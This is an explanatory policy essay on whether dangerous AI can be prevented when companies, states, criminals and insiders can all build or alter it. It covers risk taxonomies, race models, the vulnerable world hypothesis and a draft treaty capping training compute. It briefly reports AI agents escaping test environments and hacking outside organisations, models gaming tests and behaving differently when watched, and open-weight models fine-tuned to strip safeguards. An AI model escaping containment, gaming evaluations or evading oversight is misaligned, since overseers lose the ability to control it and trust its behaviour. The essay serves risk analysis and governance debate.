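# Can Dangerous AI Be Prevented When Many Actors Can Build It?

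## What dangerous AI is, how it arises and who could build it

Dangerous AI is an artificial intelligence system that is both able and liable to cause catastrophic harm, either through its own behaviour or in the hands of someone who uses it. A system may know enough to help design a weapon but be unlikely to do so because its developer has trained it to refuse. If someone removes the refusals, it meets both conditions. A system can be dangerous without malice. *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010) argued that advanced AI is worrying chiefly because people would find it hard to anticipate and control, and that a system with no hostility to anyone might still take resources people need. A system can also be dangerous without a body. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who locates the hazard mainly in the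 sophistication of the program, not in the machinery it controls at the start.

It is hard to say whether dangerous AI can be prevented, largely because so many parties could build it. Companies, states, militaries, criminals and lone individuals can all make or alter AI systems, for different reasons and with very different resources, and a rule that restrains one of them may not affect the others.

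### How developers make, alter and release a model

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers feed the network large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights. Together they make up the model, so anyone who has them can run and change it. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

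A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Altering a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to add skills and to teach the model to refuse certain requests. In one variety, distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models by distillation, excluding the cost of the model's original training. No stage of training guarantees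 the result developers want. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests (a hosted model), or publish the weights (an open-weight model). *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning or get around them with carefully worded prompts. So a capable model is very expensive to create, cheap to modify and almost free to copy, and far more people could possess a dangerous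 one than could train it.

### Yampolskiy's table of pathways

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by stage and cause. The two stages are before and after deployment (release into real use). Three of the four causes come from people or the system's surroundings, and the fourth, "independently", covers changes a system makes to itself. The entries below are his own examples.

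| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Cyberweapons, robot soldiers, sabotage by an insider, harmful training data | Bugs, badly chosen goals, a system that resists correction | A program received in a signal from extraterrestrials | A self-improving system that develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | Hackers corrupt a safe system, or a user orders it to do harm | Misread or badly thought-out commands, undetected faults | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A superhuman system that passes every test for years and then turns on people |

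Deliberate creation is the easiest path to illustrate. In 2022 researchers took a system for designing medicines and changed its reward to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Yampolskiy had imagined a similar change, in which reversing a sign makes a cancer-curing system cause cancer, but he classed it as tampering after deployment. The line between his stages has since blurred because developers now build on models that others have released. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that people had fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Removing the safeguards from a weak model does not make it catastrophic, but Casper also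 estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Most mistakes before deployment are cases of misalignment. A company that rewards a model for passing tests may get one that is good at exploiting flaws in tests, which Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly common. After deployment, the user may make the mistake. An operator would run the risk Yampolskiy had in mind by giving an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) control of a water company's software and a loosely worded order to cut costs.

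The independent path now has something close to a real case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, broke out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations. The case fits only loosely, because Yampolskiy reserved the column for systems that modify themselves, and one could as easily blame the people who built the test environments. He concedes that most problems belong in more than one cell. His larger worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and any built-in restraint may wear away in the process. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, which is a present-day sign of the risk that a system will behave well only until its release.

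The causes in the environment column, such as extraterrestrial software, are remote possibilities. Yampolskiy calls the cosmic ray highly unlikely, and his example also assumes that a single bit marks a system as friendly. A neural network has no such bit, since its behaviour depends on a vast number of weights together. Hendrycks and colleagues identify a more serious environmental cause, competition. A company may shorten its safety testing because a rival is about to release a model, without malice and perhaps without misjudging its own interests.

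Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) later adapted the scheme in *The AI Risk Repository* to classify risks from published frameworks, dropping the environment as a cause. By March 2026 they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks they could classify, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and 35% each to intentional and unintentional causes; the rest were mixed or unclear. These figures count the risks experts have written about and don't measure how likely or severe those risks are. They suggest that neither malicious people nor out-of-control AI dominates expert concern. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment and only 13% before it, yet the breaches of 2026 happened during testing.

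Yampolskiy ranks deliberate design as the most dangerous path to dangerous AI and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. He adds that nobody could do much about it once AI is widespread. But the ranking depends on the designer being competent, and the people who most want to do harm are rarely the best equipped to build a frontier model.

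### Who could build or alter one

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, including militaries, governments, would-be monopolists, hackers, criminals, doomsday cults, and unscrupulous safety researchers in need of funding. The list is a useful catalogue of bad intentions, but it leaves out everyone who might build a dangerous system unintentionally, including the best-funded developers in the world.

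Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the chips, specialists and hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading system. They want revenue and technical leadership, and they have strong commercial reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The danger comes from mistakes, systems that escape their control, and pressure to move before a competitor does.

Companies just behind the leaders have the same motives and less money. They make up some of the difference by copying the leaders through distillation, published research, hiring and sometimes theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, notes that a valuable training technique can leak in a brief conversation, but helps only a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That requirement rules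 out most criminals but not a well-funded company trying to catch up.

Some developers, including companies near the frontier, publish their models' weights. Their motive is often good, since open release supports research and gives people access to tools they could not otherwise afford. They differ from other developers in that their decision binds everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases a model with biological skills in the hope of saving lives. Even if every other team thinks the risk is too great, the least cautious team decides the outcome.

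States and their militaries want superiority over rivals, or fear that rivals will get it first. They can fund development, buy systems from companies or steal them. The RAND study describes five classes of attacker, the highest of which is a state that puts the equivalent of 1,000 specialists to work for years on a single operation, with up to $1 billion and the power to intercept communications. Military AI is also hard to fit into the definition of dangerous AI, since a weapon that destroys its owner's target is working as intended. Yampolskiy thought that telling a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon would become an important problem in its own right.

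Criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations sit two classes lower, with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it could pay for an attempt to steal one and is more than enough to alter an open-weight model. Criminals mostly want money and some distance from the crime, and have little use for a catastrophe, but terrorists may want to cause one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed at least 13 people.

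Attacks on that scale have been rare. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests this is because mass killing takes both motive and ability, and one person seldom has both. In his view, someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and much to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give disturbed loners the biologist's skill. He takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may not find disease an appealing weapon, but he considers this weak protection because the motive has to arise only once.

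The last group is insiders, whose main resource is access. An employee with a grievance, a debt or a cause could copy weights, pass on methods or sabotage a model in training. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, which have larger budgets, because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Insiders are also an exception to Amodei's rule that motive and ability rarely go together. One of his examples is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

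### Four aims that go by the name of prevention

Strictly speaking, preventing dangerous AI means that nobody ever builds it. People may also use the phrase to mean delaying its development, ensuring that only careful actors build it, or limiting the harm it does once it arrives.

The strict aim is much more demanding than delay because it has to hold for every actor in every year. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of building dangerous AI in any given year. The chance that at least one builds it within 20 years is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

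A legal cap on training compute can delay a dangerous AI system, but it cannot ensure that nobody ever builds one if training methods keep getting more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous capability today takes *R* times the compute the cap allows. If the trend continues and everyone obeys the cap, developers can lawfully reach that capability after about 8 × log₂(*R*) months, which is 27 months if *R* is 10 and about four and a half years if *R* is 100. That delay may be valuable if people use it well.

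A regulator could try to make the delay permanent by lowering the cap as efficiency improves. On the same trend, the cap would have to fall by nearly two thirds every year. After a decade it would be about one 33,000th of its original level, and might well restrict a lot of harmless computing. Efficiency could improve more slowly than this, or faster if AI systems take over more of the research.

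People hold five views on what is achievable: that prevention will fail, that a worldwide halt could work, that leading states can limit dangerous AI to a few actors, that careful developers and a slower pace can keep the risk low, and that society should prepare for dangerous AI to spread. They disagree mainly on whether careful developers can avoid accidents, whether anyone can stop tampering and misuse, how fast dangerous capabilities spread, and whether rival states will accept limits that others can check.

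## The case that prevention will fail

Pessimists think prevention will fail because it has to hold for every actor in every year. Let *p* be the chance that a single actor builds a dangerous system in a given year, *n* the number of actors and *t* the number of years. If *p* stays constant and no actor's chance depends on another's, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

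If ten actors each carry a 1% risk a year, the total risk over ten years is 63%. With two actors it is 18%, and with ten actors at half the yearly risk it is 39%. Having fewer actors or a lower yearly risk slows the rise in total risk, but the total still approaches 100% over time if *p*, the yearly risk per actor, stays constant above zero. At 0.1% a year, ten actors reach 63% after a century.

The formula doesn't explain why *p* should be anywhere near 1% for actors who would themselves suffer in a catastrophe. Pessimists try to explain this in the rest of their case.

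### Well-meaning actors

A developer who cares only about the common good can still do great harm by misjudging it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this becomes more likely as more people are free to act alone. Suppose several actors could each publish the weights of a capable model, and that publication would be harmful, with a true value to the world of −1. Nobody knows the true value, so each actor estimates it, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. An actor publishes if their estimate is positive, which happens when they overestimate the value by more than 1. A single actor makes that mistake 16% of the time. With five actors, at least one makes it 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97% of the time.

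In this example, the most hopeful estimate decides the outcome, and the most hopeful of many estimates is usually too hopeful, even though the estimates are right on average and nobody is selfish or reckless. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was the greater harm.

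Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold for four actors is 1 instead of 0, which cuts the chance of a wrong decision in the example from about 50% to 9%. Actors can also agree to follow a majority vote, which cuts the chance for five actors from 58% to 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules.

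These remedies work only among people who recognise the situation and accept the group's decision. If developers defer to national law instead, the curse reappears between countries, because the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid. The curse also works in reverse, since the least enthusiastic state can block a treaty that needs every signature.

One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved of doing so, and the papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that slightly more unilateral action helped them. This seems a fair answer for most of science. For AI, a more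 important consideration is that the worst result of releasing a dangerous model may not be limited, as the worst result of leaking a document usually is.

### Competitors

Most frontier developers also want to build powerful AI before their rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how this competition affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

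A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which can overcome any difference in skill if *μ* is 1 but only a small difference if *μ* is 6.

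Take the simplest case, in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival to success is worth *s* × *e*. The price is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until gain and loss balance:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

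The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

The model has two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows every other team's as well. Their longer formulas give the following risks of disaster. In each cell, the first figure is for two teams and the second is for five.

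| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts matter as much as skill, full enmity (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1) | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| Skill matters more, full enmity (*μ* = 4, *e* = 1) | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |
| Skill matters most, half the enmity (*μ* = 6, *e* = 0.5) | 0%, 0% | 2.1%, 0.5% | 8%, 19% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability (the bottom row). In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, so two evenly matched teams take almost none.

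Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the AI industry, so the percentages are only illustrations. But the model shows that the opening formula may understate the risk, because it holds *p* fixed as *n* grows, and in a race more competitors can also make the winner more reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

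Later models reach different conclusions, especially about information. In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck by giving each of two states a chance of winning that depends on its lead and on how decisive a lead is. With a lead of half a point, a state wins about 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and this usually outweighs the harm done when states learn they are close. Their example of the damage ignorance can do is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Fear of a German bomb drove the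 project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help had he known the Germans would fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance, instead of choosing a safety level once. Safety research advances at a steady pace. If the better model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (staying close to what safety research can handle) are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. So self-interested rivals can restrain themselves without a government if the danger is great enough and they know it.

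But the risk that firms consider great enough to slow down for may alarm everyone else. Suppose racing would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year and pacing by 5%, and that the risk is constant once models get ahead of safety research. Firms that start level then do better by pacing together only if the yearly chance of disaster exceeds 5%, the difference between the two growth rates. A 5% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they counted society's losses as well as their own. Governments may be no stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

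Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. That is a reason to make companies disclose what their unreleased AI systems can do, whereas the 2013 model suggests the opposite.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence of how people behave. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. A game cannot reproduce the fear of an actual catastrophe, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Real laggards might instead hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

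These later models each have two players, so they provide little evidence about large numbers of actors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also uses a two-player model, lists this as a limitation because the actual race may include private companies and smaller states.

### People who want a catastrophe

Better judgement and a truce between competitors would not stop people who intend mass harm. Such people are central to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

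Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

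Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. In that world, Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading it. A ban on nuclear physics would have left many physicists out of work and guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, but too late to save many others. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would deter them.

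A technology could be somewhat harder to use than that and still destroy civilisation, if it did enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects that someone would destroy civilisation within a few years.

On this scale, training a frontier model is more like the real Manhattan Project, while altering an open-weight model is closer to making the hypothetical bomb from glass and batteries. The hypothesis's relevance to AI therefore depends mainly on how much damage one person will be able to do with a model that anyone can download, which cannot be inferred from the hypothesis itself.

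Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities in which ordinary incentives are enough to cause catastrophe, even without an apocalyptic residual. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations ruled it out. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition and resolving the doubt had required ten more years of study. The project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, much as the teams in the race models do.

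He rejects giving up technological progress altogether, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also thinks changing people's motives would not help much. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since those who remained could still be enough to cause a disaster.

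That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's example of preventive policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would need some authority to make every state take part and to stop them from using such weapons or racing to build them. Both would have to be in place early, since the warning might come only hours or days before the attack.

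Bostrom does not say that the world should do this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and denies that it means civilisation is doomed. He also accepts that total surveillance could entrench a despot and that a world government could be permanently captured. He claims only that if the hypothesis is true, piecemeal measures will not be enough for the worst inventions.

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, that nobody had produced data over time showing that small groups are getting more destructive. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the killing power of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker against Bostrom, because a black ball would break the trend. The trend would also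 have looked reassuring in 1944, a year before the first nuclear weapon. Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that planning around extreme cases makes bad policy, and that extreme disasters caused by too much government deserve the same attention as those caused by too little.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disputes the comparison of invention to drawing blindly from an urn. Engineers build on existing technologies, so researchers could map what is coming and spot many dangers before anyone invents them. Such mapping would suit AI fairly well, since each model resembles the last, although a map of dangerous inventions would also help people who want to cause harm. Ćirković adds that oppression produces some of the people who want to destroy everything, so a surveillance state might enlarge the group it was meant to stop.

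Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a ruinous technology is extremely unlikely to emerge even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks much of the dispute over AI risk depends on which hypothesis people believe, often without having examined it. Someone who expects a friendly world will see the Panopticon as a monstrous sacrifice to avert a remote danger. Nielsen held that view for most of his life and came to doubt it, but he still wants a solution that keeps the benefits of liberal institutions.

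### One dominant AI

Some writers have hoped that AI itself would solve the problem. The first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might be benevolent and become a "singleton", a power with no serious rival. It could then stop anyone from building a malevolent superintelligence. In the formula, *n* would fall to zero after the first success.

Yampolskiy thinks using a benevolent AI to stop malevolent ones might work but is very likely to fail, because a malevolent system may come first or the benevolent one may lack the power to police everyone else. He adds that a war between AI systems could be extremely dangerous for people, so a benevolent system that comes second may not protect them.

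In the race models, the winner of a close race is likely to have skimped on safety, so its AI would make a poor permanent guardian. A developer that announced a plan to build a guardian would also raise the stakes for its rivals, who would be competing to avoid permanent rule by somebody else's machine. To build a trustworthy guardian, developers must know how to make a very powerful AI safe. If they do, the danger from accidents is much smaller even without a guardian, although people who want to do harm would remain a threat.

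### How much the arithmetic proves

The pessimists are right that a constant risk, repeated forever, ends in failure, but it is much less clear that the risk is constant. Governments and companies can change both the yearly risk from each actor (*p*) and the number of actors (*n*). If they halved *p* and cut *n* from ten to two, the chance of failure within ten years would drop from 63% to just under 10%. Reducing the number of actors may also lower the risk from each one, because developers with fewer rivals usually have less reason to cut corners.

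The formula also assumes that the actors' risks are independent, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool and train their models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their common method is badly flawed, which would give each actor a 10% yearly risk. Otherwise the method is sound and the risk is zero. The average is still 1% per actor per year, but the chance of at least one dangerous AI in ten years falls from 63% to about 10%. This is only partly reassuring, because the expected number of dangerous systems is the same. They would all arrive if the method is flawed, with ten actors making the same mistake at once. Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, because actors who make the same errors add little to the chance that somebody misjudges. Malicious actors probably fit the original formula better, since one person's wish to do harm has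 little to do with another's.

The total risk can also stay well below 100% even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. If each of ten actors has a 1% risk of building a dangerous AI in the first year, and that risk halves every year, the chance that any of them ever builds one is about 18%. The total depends on how fast the yearly risk falls. If each actor's risk instead fell to half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third, a quarter of 1% in the fourth, and so on, the total would approach 100%, but it would take nearly six centuries to pass 50%.

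But the number of actors is unlikely to stay at ten as training costs fall. If it doubled every year while each actor's risk halved, the total risk would stay about the same, and failure would again be only a matter of time. For prevention to have a lasting chance, the product of *n* and *p* has to shrink quickly, which means safety has to improve much faster than the technology spreads. No one has shown that it will or that it can't.

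### Opposite lessons from the same premise

People who agree that somebody will build dangerous AI draw very different conclusions. Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic, thinks very little can prevent deliberately malevolent AI until societies make creating it a crime. Such a law would not deter what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's analysis points to drastic controls, at least if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

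Others conclude that governments should not try to restrain AI development. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Thierer (2023) calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would never give up a capability that their adversaries are developing. He rejects a global regulator and mass surveillance as unworkable and unwise, and thinks sweeping controls could create worse dangers, including hostility between nations. He argues that the United States should match its adversaries' capabilities while relying on constant dialogue and "soft law", meaning informal rules and professional norms. He does accept stricter limits on some uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

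The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026, dismisses a treaty modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. It argues that it is already too late to keep hacking tools from spreading, because Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. It proposes helping Americans stay ahead in finding and fixing weaknesses. This is a reasonable policy for cyberattacks, which defenders can survive and learn from, but it does less for the other dangers. A country with the best AI can still be harmed by its own companies' accidents and by criminals who already have a capable model.

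Anna August, who audits AI systems, starts from the same premise. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) writes that no company or country can risk stopping first, so a pause will probably not come. She proposes that governments instead require developers to register frontier models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products. These rules would not stop a determined actor, but they could lower *p* for the companies that can currently build the most powerful systems, without requiring any of them to slow down.

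The unwillingness to stop first may depend partly on what each actor expects the others to do, though August, Thierer and the Free Beacon all treat it as a given. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, firms will race if they expect others to race and can hold back if they expect restraint, so a widespread belief that nobody will stop can be enough to make it true.

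## The case for a worldwide halt

Supporters of a worldwide halt agree with the pessimists that one failure anywhere could be catastrophic, and conclude that everyone has to stop. Their main concern is superintelligence. They think nobody knows how to make such a system do what its builders intend. If they are right, it would threaten the country that built it as much as that country's enemies, and no state would gain anything by winning the race to build it.

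The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. The institute, an American nonprofit, launched the statement in October 2025. Early signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify exactly what governments should forbid or how they would enforce the ban.

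### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would limit training compute. The researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

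| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it, with monitoring and only approved techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at monitored sites |
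| Running existing models | Allowed |

Sixteen H100s, AI chips from the American company NVIDIA, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size is therefore too slow to be much use for banned training. It could more easily break the limit on further training, because it would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

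Many models already exceed the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could lawfully train another with that much compute. The limit is this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will let developers train more capable models with the same compute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. The United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships to comply with it.

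Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to reduce the loss by exempting specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, and by letting people keep the models they have. Most of the loss would therefore be future progress. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

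A reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably decide against a halt. The comparison also assumes the halt works. If it fails, the world will have given up some of the benefits and still face the danger.

The draft does little about criminals who alter models that are already public. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model usually takes far less than 10²² FLOP, so it would need no approval. The draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using weights they have already downloaded, and it aims only to prevent large modifications.

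### Why one country cannot do it alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a figure of seven months for the gap between the two countries. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Catching up here means reaching the point where the leader stopped, and nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence.

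The draft therefore puts the United States and China in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by a technical body that handles the details. The head of that body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could own and buy AI chips, while outsiders could get neither chips nor the equipment to make them.

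An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The proposal cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. It also mentions the less encouraging case of North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

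Neither precedent involves a great power, and the draft agreement is weakest against the two countries that would lead it, China and the United States. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To make up for this, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence operations and lets any member take protective action first and face the council's review afterwards. In practice, the halt between the two would depend on each fearing what the other might do.

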